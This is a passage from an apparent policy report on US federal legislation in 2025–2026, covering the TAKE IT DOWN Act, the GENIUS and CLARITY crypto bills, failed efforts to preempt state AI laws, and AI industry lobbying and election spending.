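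Other parts of the drafting are weaker. The removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions," while the criminal section treats those and digital forgeries separately. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) says a court could therefore conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes at all, but it also gives good reasons to read the law as requiring removal. The act also leaves unclear whether a platform could use Section 230 as a defense against the FTC. A technical adviser might have caught both problems, but neither slowed the bill down.

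### How the bill passed

Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, and the Senate passed it that December without objection. Congressional leaders added it to a must-pass year-end spending package. Trump and Elon Musk then attacked the package as bloated, and the leaders dropped the bill when they cut the package down. In April 2025, Representative Debbie Dingell complained, "This bill should already be law" (*Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites*, Congressional Record, 2025).

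The sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it in February, again without objection. The House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing in March and approved the House version on April 8 by 49 votes to 1, with no amendments. On April 28 the full House passed the Senate's bill 409 to 2. The two opponents were Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison. Massie called the bill "a slippery slope, ripe for abuse," Fox News reported.

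First Lady Melania Trump met victims at the Capitol in March and urged the House to act. The next day President Trump told Congress that he looked forward to signing the bill. She later thanked House Republican leaders for speeding it up, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Applauds the Passage* (2025). The Senate had passed the bill once before she took up the cause, so her support can't explain its popularity there. She probably mattered more in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson had let the Kids Online Safety Act expire a few months earlier.

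### Why the deepfake law was easy to pass

Members of Congress could point to victims among their own constituents. Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her Texas school used AI to make nude pictures of her, and she campaigned for the bill with Cruz, her senator. In the House debate, Gus Bilirakis described a teacher in his Florida district who had made explicit images from his students' yearbook photos. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, had just visited the family of a 16-year-old constituent who died after an online extortion scheme. Few members could describe a constituent who had been comparably harmed by a frontier model.

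The law also had close precedents. Nearly every state already banned publishing intimate images without consent, and 30 explicitly covered sexual deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Since 2022, federal law had let victims sue the person who published an image. The law's removal process resembles one Congress created in 1998 for pirated music and films. These precedents made the bill easier to write and defend, but the federal ban still came more than a decade after states began passing such laws.

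The industry had little to lose from the bill, and more than 120 organizations endorsed it, including Meta, Google, TikTok, X and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Large platforms already had ways to report such images, and few respectable companies would want to defend hosting them. The act also avoided the two disputes that had blocked the privacy bills, because it neither gave individuals a new right to sue nor preempted state laws. The Congressional Budget Office's *Commerce and Consumer Regulatory Legislation* (2025) estimated the FTC's own costs at only $4 million through 2030.

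The Kids Online Safety Act also had grieving parents behind it and had passed the Senate easily, but it did not become law in 2025. Its duty of care could have affected how platforms keep users' attention and sell advertising, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, fought it. The deepfake bill cost the companies less, which probably explains part of the difference in outcome, though the children's bill also raised broader censorship worries because it covered many more kinds of content.

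### The civil liberties objections

Most critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act accepted the need to help victims but objected to the removal process. A platform risks an FTC penalty if it leaves an image up, but is protected from lawsuits if it removes a lawful one in good faith. It therefore has a strong reason to remove images before checking whether a request is valid, especially with only 48 hours to decide. Unlike the 1998 copyright law, the act gives the person who posted the image no way to appeal and has no specific penalty for a false request.

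Some critics feared political misuse. Trump told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too," saying that nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make this kind of abuse a crime, worried that officials would enforce the removal rules selectively. IssueVoter's *Should online platforms be required to remove nonconsensual intimate images?* quotes other opponents who thought the act would push companies to weaken encryption. The act exempts email but does not clearly exempt private messaging, and a service that cannot read its users' messages cannot search them for copies of an image.

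Supporters answered that the bill was narrow. The sponsors pointed out that a fake must be realistic enough to deceive a reasonable person, and the lawyer Bond (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, told House members that the approach was constitutional and targeted. The highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws against free-speech challenges. These are good answers on the criminal ban. But most of the state laws had no removal process like the federal one, so the rulings are little help in predicting whether platforms will take down lawful posts. The bill offers some protection, since a request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and the FTC can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply." An appeal process would have been better, and would not obviously have lost the bill any votes.

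### What the GENIUS Act requires of stablecoin issuers

Stablecoins were a harder subject, with much more money at stake. A company that issues one takes a customer's dollar, gives the customer a token, and invests the dollar, often in short-term government debt. People use the tokens to trade other cryptocurrencies or send money abroad. If holders doubt that the company has the money, they all try to redeem their tokens at once, as in a bank run. In March 2023 USDC, one of the largest stablecoins, briefly fell below 90 cents because part of its reserve was stuck in a failed bank.

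Under the GENIUS Act, most companies that issue stablecoins in the United States need approval from a federal or state regulator. They must hold at least a dollar of safe reserves for every dollar of tokens (Congressional Research Service, 2025), publish the contents of those reserves every month, and pay no interest to holders. If an issuer goes bankrupt, its customers have first claim on the reserves. Issuers must also follow the money-laundering rules that apply to banks and certify to regulators that they have systems for doing so. Issuers with up to $10 billion in tokens can choose a state regulator if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal ones.

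Members of Congress could judge most of the stablecoin bill without understanding how a blockchain works. They borrowed its main rules from those for banks and money market funds, and they assigned oversight to agencies that already supervised banks. A stablecoin is easy to define by the promise its issuer makes. Although the technology was new, Congress had most of the precedents that it lacks for frontier AI.

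In return, the companies got legal recognition. Under President Joe Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued that many crypto tokens were securities that companies were selling illegally, and in 2023 it sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange. The GENIUS Act confirms that approved payment stablecoins are neither securities nor commodities, as the law firm Katten notes. Trump's appointees had dropped the Coinbase case by the time the act passed, but a later president's appointees could have brought similar cases. The industry was willing to accept reserve rules and inspections because only a statute could give it lasting protection.

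### The failed vote of May 2025 and the compromise that followed

The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill in March 2025 with five Democratic votes. Supporters expected an easy win on the floor, but on May 8 a vote to begin debate failed 48 to 49, short of the 60 votes it needed. Several Democrats who had favored a stablecoin law, led by Ruben Gallego of Arizona, said the text was too weak on money laundering and foreign issuers. Democrats were also angry about Trump's financial interest in stablecoins. A week before the vote, his family's crypto company had announced that an Abu Dhabi investment firm would use the company's stablecoin for a $2 billion deal.

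Negotiators tightened some of the rules, and on May 19 the Senate voted 66 to 32 to advance the bill. It passed the bill 68 to 30 on June 17, with 18 Democrats in favor. In July a group of House Republicans who wanted a ban on a government digital currency delayed floor action, and Trump had to persuade them to relent. The House then passed the Senate's text 308 to 122 (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2025, *The GENIUS Act*).

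The filibuster gave Gallego's group a way to improve a bill they already wanted. The group, the Republicans and the industry all had something to gain from an agreement. Gallego's group did not get everything, since the act does not stop a president's family from owning a stablecoin business, which was one of the main reasons Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats still voted no.

### Crypto election spending in 2024

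The crypto industry had also made opposition politically risky. Its main political group, Fairshake, was a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Coinbase, the crypto company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz provided most of its funds. Fairshake and two sister groups spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections.

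About $40 million of that went to defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Another $10 million paid for attacks on Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. The groups also helped Democrats they considered friendly, including Gallego and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, with about $10 million each. Their advertisements rarely mentioned crypto, since few voters cared about it. The advertisements were meant more to warn other politicians than to change the public's mind.

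Fairshake's spending probably made skeptics quieter and sped up the GENIUS Act, but nobody can measure how many votes it moved. Brown lost, a supporter of the industry took over his committee, and Gallego and Slotkin both voted for the final bill. However, Trump won Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might have lost anyway. In May 2024, before Fairshake had spent most of its money, 71 House Democrats voted for a broader crypto bill. And Gallego led the group that blocked the GENIUS Act until its sponsors changed it. AI companies and investors have since set up super PACs modeled on Fairshake.

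### The crypto market bill

On the same day as the stablecoin vote, the House passed a bill that the industry wanted even more, by 294 to 134 with 78 Democrats in favor. The CLARITY Act would settle which other crypto tokens fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission and which fall under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which the industry generally prefers. More than a year later, the Senate had not passed it.

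One reason was a fight between banks and crypto firms over a gap in the GENIUS Act. The act bans issuers from paying interest on stablecoins but does not clearly stop an exchange such as Coinbase from paying "rewards" to customers who hold them. Banks feared that customers would move their deposits into stablecoins and wanted the CLARITY Act to close the gap, while crypto firms wanted to keep a profitable product. In January 2026 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, withdrew his support for the Senate draft over this and other provisions. "We'd rather have no bill than a bad bill," he wrote, and the Senate Banking Committee postponed its markup within hours.

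Democrats also wanted rules on government officials' crypto businesses, and senators disagreed about how to treat decentralized finance, meaning trading software that runs without a company in the middle. These two disputes and the one involving the banks were still blocking the bill in July (Mathew, 2026, *CLARITY Act Stalls*). On September 13, Republicans published a 635-page "final" offer with ethics rules that Trump supported (Ng, 2026, *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text*). The banks and crypto firms still disagreed the day before the vote (PYMNTS, 2026, *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance*).

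On September 15 the Senate rejected a motion to take up the bill, 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). At least four Republicans did not vote for the motion, though a majority leader sometimes votes no on a losing motion so that he can bring it back. It is hard to tell how much of the defeat came from the banks and how much from the ethics dispute.

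The bill was still pending in mid-November, when its Republican champion, Cynthia Lummis, was trying to answer the Democrats' objections (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). By early December, there was no sign of another vote. The bill expires on January 3, 2027, and Democrats won control of the next Congress in the midterms. One crypto executive expects the bill to remain stuck until 2028 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*).

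### When companies prefer a law to no law

The same Congress considered both crypto bills, and many of the same lobbyists and the same election money backed them, so the amount of lobbying can't explain why the stablecoin bill passed and the CLARITY Act stalled. The more important factor is how the affected companies would fare without a law. A future regulator might have called stablecoin issuers' business illegal, so the issuers preferred a fairly strict law to none. Banks didn't need the CLARITY Act, and by January 2026 Coinbase preferred no law to the proposed version.

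This tendency has exceptions. The 2022 privacy bill failed even though much of the tech industry supported it. In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a ban, despite a large lobbying campaign by TikTok. But TikTok was a single company with a foreign owner, and the law's supporters could present it as a national security measure. American AI developers are much harder to single out in that way.

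Frontier AI developers are better off without a federal law than stablecoin issuers were. They can release and sell their models without federal approval, and no agency has claimed that the models themselves are illegal. A federal law that only added duties would offer them little, although some might welcome rules that also bound their rivals. Many of them most want a federal law that overrides state laws.

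## The attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it, and a second attempt failed that autumn. Trump then targeted state AI laws by executive order, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt them permanently.

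### The ten-year moratorium in the House budget bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text on May 11, two days before its markup. The text barred states and local governments from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems," as quoted in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. That covered far more than frontier AI, since a program that sorts job applications can be an automated decision system. Before the House voted, the drafters exempted state laws with criminal penalties and limited the ban to systems that had "entered into interstate commerce," according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The second change probably exempted few systems, because companies sell most of them across state lines.

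States had already passed many AI laws when the moratorium was proposed. CalMatters (2025) reported that Stanford researchers had counted 131 in 43 states since 2016, and that the moratorium threatened 20 laws and 30 pending proposals in California alone.

The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025), in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The moratorium was easy to overlook in a bill about taxes and health care. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, complained that it was nearly 300 pages in (Merkley (2025), in *AI Civil Rights Act*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she would not support a final version that included the moratorium. House leaders could not easily ignore her because the bill had passed by only one vote.

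### Broadband money and the Byrd rule

Republicans chose the budget bill to get around the filibuster, but a plain ban on state laws would probably have broken the Byrd rule because it neither spends nor raises money. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought Republicans had few ways around this. They could hope that no senator objected, or pressure the parliamentarian, the official who advises the Senate on its rules.

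Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, instead turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A 2021 law had created BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that pays states to extend broadband to places without it. Cruz's bill added $500 million to the program and required states to stop enforcing AI laws if they wanted funding. It also set aside $25 million for contracts on AI infrastructure. Axios (2025) reported that the Congressional Budget Office could now assign parts of the provision a small budgetary effect, which helped it get past the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough. She accepted it on June 21, in what Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called a surprise move.

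Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text put the whole $42 billion at risk. Split evenly among 50 states, the new money comes to $10 million each and the whole amount to about $850 million each, so they were arguing about whether a state could afford to refuse the condition. MacDonough reopened her review. On June 27 Senate Democrats announced that she would allow the condition only if it applied to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

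The wording was still a problem. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, concluded that a court would most likely apply the condition to all of the money. They also thought that companies could use the moratorium in court against a state that had accepted it, as airlines have used a 1978 law that preempts state rules on fares and routes. A state might then lose not only a grant but also the power to enforce its AI laws.

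The Byrd rule left Cruz with two poor choices. Threatening to withhold $42 billion in broadband grants would have made most states comply, but the parliamentarian would not allow it. The rules did allow him to threaten $500 million, but a state as rich as California could have gone without its share. Tying the moratorium to broadband also gave senators from rural states a new reason to object. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) lists the link to broadband grants among the main reasons the plan failed.

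### Who wanted the moratorium and who fought it

The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's AI and crypto adviser, David Sacks, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also supported it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

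The opposition was much broader and included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and state legislators from all 50 states, as Inside Privacy reported. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. The Teamsters union, the NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also joined the opposition. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to Congress that the moratorium would be a license to sell dangerous products.

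Few of these opponents were talking about frontier models. One group, the Alliance for Secure AI, did prepare advertisements about AI "going rogue" for conservative viewers in Washington, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). But most wanted to protect laws on deepfakes, children's safety or artists' voices, or objected on principle to the federal government overruling the states.

Many of the conservatives who objected to the moratorium did not want Congress to regulate AI instead. Senator Rand Paul opposed the moratorium as federal overreach. John Cornyn of Texas worried about its effect on a new AI law in his state, but doubted that Congress could write rules that would keep up with the technology. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, wrote that he recognized the risks of overregulation and of Chinese competition, but objected to the moratorium's broad definitions (Daily Caller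 News Foundation). Preemption had shifted the debate from how dangerous AI is to who may regulate it, and conservatives who disliked AI regulation could oppose the industry on the second question.

### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise and the vote of July 1

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the moratorium's loudest critic in her party. Her state has a large country music industry and had passed the ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz under which the moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and images.

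The exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) wrote that night that the clause would cause a great deal of litigation and that the exemptions seemed not to protect the laws they were meant for. The ELVIS Act, for example, exists to stop people from using AI in a certain way, so a company could always argue that it burdens AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that lawsuits over the word "burden" might produce a new patchwork. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids," quoted by Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

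Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday evening and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. She cited Congress's earlier failures as a reason to leave the states alone. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, and she gave the lack of a privacy law as an example.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Later that day it passed the rest of the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

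### Why the 99-1 vote overstates the agreement

Blackburn and Cantwell needed 51 votes, so four Republicans would be enough if all 47 Democrats supported them. Once the deal had collapsed, Cruz expected to lose and stopped fighting. He proposed adopting the amendment by voice vote, which records no names, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios reported. Cruz admitted that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter," as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, and then voted for removal himself. A Republican who voted to keep the provision would have gained nothing, since it was going to be removed anyway, and would have given opponents material for an attack ad. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, although he opposed the budget bill as a whole.

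A vote on the compromise would have been much closer. Cruz, who said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement," was probably too confident when he said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with him (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). News From The States reported that Republicans Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Jerry Moran were still likely to vote against a moratorium, and Paul had said he would support removing it. Those four and a united Democratic party could have removed it without Blackburn, though the exemptions might have satisfied one of them.

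The Center for American Progress, which had campaigned against the moratorium, attributed the defeat to the way Cruz had to write the provision for reconciliation. It was careful not to claim that nearly every senator opposes preemption. The vote shows that this version lacked a simple majority, but it shows very little about how many senators would accept another one.

### The defense bill attempt of late 2025

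Supporters tried again in November with the annual defense authorization bill. They had reason to think it might work, since most successful federal lawmaking on AI since 2022 had gone through that bill (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The Byrd rule does not apply to it, so supporters did not have to tie the override to broadband.

Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort, which mainly targeted bills and laws in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for preemption. Trump told Congress on social media to "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill." But the sponsors never published a text, and members heard of several versions, some of which would have replaced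 the state rules with a narrow set of federal standards.

The leaders of the armed services committees did not want the measure to override state AI laws in their defense bill. The California Attorney General urged Congress to keep to national defense and wrote that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling." On December 2, Majority Leader John Thune said, "Both sides are kind of dug in," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The same day, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure.

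Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the defeat on the sponsors' opening demand for preemption with no meaningful federal standard, which united the Trump ally Steve Bannon with Senator Bernie Sanders, child safety groups and people worried about catastrophic risks. The article predicted that the industry would have to concede more in the next round. That was partly right, since the House draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 combined a three-year preemption with new duties for developers.

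### The executive order of December 11, 2025

Nine days after Scalise gave up, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and any that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category matters most for frontier AI, because California's SB 53 is a disclosure law.

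Trump's order also put a condition on money from the broadband program. States expected to have about $21 billion left after paying for their networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). A state with a law on the Commerce Department's list cannot have its share of the leftover money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Five months earlier, the Senate had refused to attach a similar condition to a much smaller sum. The order also required other agencies to consider whether they could make a state promise not to enforce such a law while it received a grant.

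The order does not itself cancel any state law. A president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can preempt state law. Government lawyers therefore have to persuade judges that a law is already invalid. They can argue that it conflicts with existing federal rules, but Congress has passed no frontier AI law. They can also argue that it interferes unconstitutionally with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the pork came from other states.

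The funding conditions have a similar weakness, because Congress controls federal spending and agencies can add only conditions that a statute permits. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards. The commission regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to the commission's view that its powers cover AI. In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expected legal hurdles and called the order's full effect uncertain.

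The threat of a lawsuit and the loss of a broadband grant can deter a legislature even if the threat would not hold up in court. But states went on to pass more than a hundred AI laws in the first half of 2026. The order itself presents its measures against state laws as temporary, until a national standard exists, and says the administration must act with Congress to create one.

### The White House framework of March 2026

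Trump had asked his advisers to draft that standard. The White House released the result, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on March 20. It is three pages of recommendations to Congress and has no legal force.

It calls for three limits on states. They could not regulate AI development, on the grounds that it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. They could not punish a developer for someone else's use of its model to break the law. They could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it. States would keep their zoning powers over data centers, their rules for their own use of AI, and their laws "of general applicability," including ones that protect children and consumers.

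That last phrase may protect fewer state laws than it seems to. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, points out that lawyers sometimes use the phrase for laws that do not single out a particular field. On that reading, a state could apply its general ban on child sexual abuse material to AI images but might lose a child safety law written for chatbots. The December order had said the proposal must leave state child safety laws on AI alone.

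The first limit matters most for frontier AI. Kraus thinks it would probably override SB 53's requirement that companies publish a safety framework and follow it, though perhaps not its rules on reporting incidents. The White House proposed almost nothing to replace such state rules. It advised Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, and its only recommendation on frontier models is that national security agencies should have the technical skill to understand them and plan for potential concerns, partly by consulting developers. If Congress enacted these recommendations unchanged, no government in the United States could require a company to show that it had tested a new model for dangerous abilities.

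Speaker Mike Johnson and Cruz supported the framework. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed it as a national alternative to 50 state standards (*White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*). Cantwell responded politely, saying the framework "identifies key areas to address."

Two days earlier, Blackburn, a Republican, had released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. It would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, allow new private lawsuits and end Section 230. According to the law firm Steptoe, it would override state child safety laws only where they directly conflicted with federal ones. Despite its title, the draft was closer to what many Democrats wanted than to the president's plan. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expected both parties to oppose the preemption section.

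### The case for one national rule

A developer can't easily train one version of a frontier model for New York and another for Texas, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for the whole country, including for people who can't vote for its legislature. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made the constitutional version of this argument, saying that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce (Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025)).

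Supporters also argue that a company that sells in every state has to follow each new law and pay lawyers to interpret it, which is hardest for small firms. They also fear that the resulting delay would help China. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta backs, said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down."

The argument about state borders is a good one for the development of models but weaker for their use in hiring, schools or medicine, which states have long regulated in different ways. The argument about cost is strongest when state laws contradict each other, because when they only overlap, a company can satisfy them all by following the strictest. Protecting small firms is also a poor reason to override a law like SB 53, whose main duties fall on large developers. The strength of the argument about competition with China depends largely on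 what the state law requires. Publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a frontier model, but a state that made developers liable for everything their customers did could slow them down considerably.

### The case for leaving state laws in force

Opponents' main complaint in 2025 was that Congress would remove the state rules and put nothing in their place. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the moratorium would have stopped states from protecting residents "while offering nothing in return at the federal level." Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that banning state rules without setting federal ones is itself a decision, because it puts innovation ahead of everything else.

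States also now make most American rules on technology. They can respond to a new harm within a year, and Congress can watch how a state law works before copying it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, said that new concerns were likely to come up during the ten-year moratorium and that legislators needed to be able to respond.

TechNet, a trade association, answered that a pause would help Congress write a national framework with the industry. But a pause would also remove the companies' best reason to want one. As long as states can act, a developer that dislikes their laws can gain from a federal bargain. With ten years of freedom from state rules guaranteed, it would have much less to gain, and the history of the privacy bills suggests that Congress would not have hurried. An expiration date helps only if it comes soon enough for companies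 to worry about what follows.

This argument works only against preemption without a federal standard. Cantwell said after the July vote that senators could now work on a national framework, and Blackburn wanted states to keep their powers only until Congress had passed certain laws. The two sides could negotiate how strong a federal standard would have to be and how long it should displace state rules.

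### Why the industry needs 60 votes too

When Congress does nothing, AI companies avoid federal duties, but they can't get rid of state laws without an act of Congress. The filibuster is therefore an obstacle for them as well as for people who want safety rules. Reconciliation could bypass the filibuster in 2025, but only to put a condition on federal money, which states could turn down, and even that could not get 50 votes.

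Under the ordinary rules, a preemption law needs the votes of at least seven Democrats, and more if Republicans such as Hawley and Paul refuse to support it. Most Democrats who might vote for one want real duties for developers in return, so the two parties face much the same bargain that failed on privacy.

The coalition that beat the moratorium cannot easily pass a safety law either. Its members agreed that states should keep their powers, but Paul and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who helped lead the fight, would want very different things from a federal AI bill. Sarah Huckabee Sanders celebrated the result as a win for Republican governors and for Trump's budget bill.

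The two defeats are good evidence against the simplest version of the lobbying explanation. Some of the world's richest companies asked for preemption, with support from the president and Republican leaders in both chambers, and lost twice in one year. But they were trying to pass legislation, which is harder than blocking it. To stop a bill that would put duties on them, they would need to persuade only a committee chair, a Speaker or 41 senators.

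## AI lobbying and election spending

AI companies, and the far larger number of businesses that use their products, employ thousands of people to lobby Congress. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26 percent of the total, reported working on AI in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. Since August 2025, AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on election campaigns.

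### How Public Citizen counted AI lobbyists

Federal lobbyists file quarterly reports that name the client, the general issue and, in a free-text box, the specific subjects they raised. Tanglis and O'Grady, of the consumer group Public Citizen, searched six years of these reports for artificial intelligence, data centers, autonomous vehicles and a few related terms. They counted a lobbyist for any year with at least one mention, so someone who spent the year on tax credits and brought up AI once counts the same as someone who worked full time on preemption.

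Ninety percent of the lobbyists mentioned AI itself, so the wide search terms don't inflate the total much. The count also misses some people. A lobbyist who reports only "energy infrastructure" may be working for a data center company, and people don't have to register if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their time working for a client.

Many clients share lobbyists, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client and found 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairs, and unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the rest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit, which makes tax software, with 51.

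A quarter of lobbyists dealt with AI, but AI work brought in only about 2 percent of lobbying money in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year. All reported federal lobbying came to $5.33 billion, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. The comparison is rough because the two sources count differently, but most of the 3,570 lobbyists who dealt with AI probably spent little of their time on it.

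Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." But their figures give a reason to doubt this, because AI lobbying was low and flat from 2020 to 2022, and Congress passed no general AI law in those years either.

### What the companies spent in 2026

Meta spends more on lobbying than any other big technology company. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 and about $6 million in the second. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third. Over those nine months, Meta spent about $19 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent roughly the same, judging by figures in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO.

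Meta's lobbying spending has barely changed in a year. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that it spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025. The growth has come from AI specialists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, which POGO calculates was 61 percent more than a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first-quarter spending rose from $360,000 in 2025 to $1.6 million in 2026, and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1 million.

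Much of the lobbying behind these increases concerned matters other than AI legislation. In early 2026 Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over the acceptable military uses of its models, and it listed that dispute among the subjects it raised with lawmakers. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department put export controls on the company in June, and how it had to take models offline while it negotiated. A company in that position would hire more lobbyists even if Congress had no AI bills. Meta's reports cover children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, and don't break down its spending by subject.

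Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. No group that wants strict AI rules has a similar number. But other industries sometimes lobby for AI rules. Axios (2025) reported that the Recording Industry Association of America spent $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2025 lobbying on copyright, AI and trade, including on a bill that would make companies liable for unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or face.

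### What each company wants from Congress

Nearly all the large companies want Congress to preempt state AI laws, and they disagree mainly about what should replace them.

Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI startups, wants Congress to punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development mostly unregulated. It argues that rules on development would burden small firms most. Meta wants a single, light national standard. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists both companies and OpenAI as opponents of state regulation.

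OpenAI's position has been harder to classify. Sam Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for AI in 2023 and warned against them in 2025. In March 2025 the company proposed to the White House that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government should get relief from state rules. The proposal would have given OpenAI federal preemption of those rules with very few binding duties.

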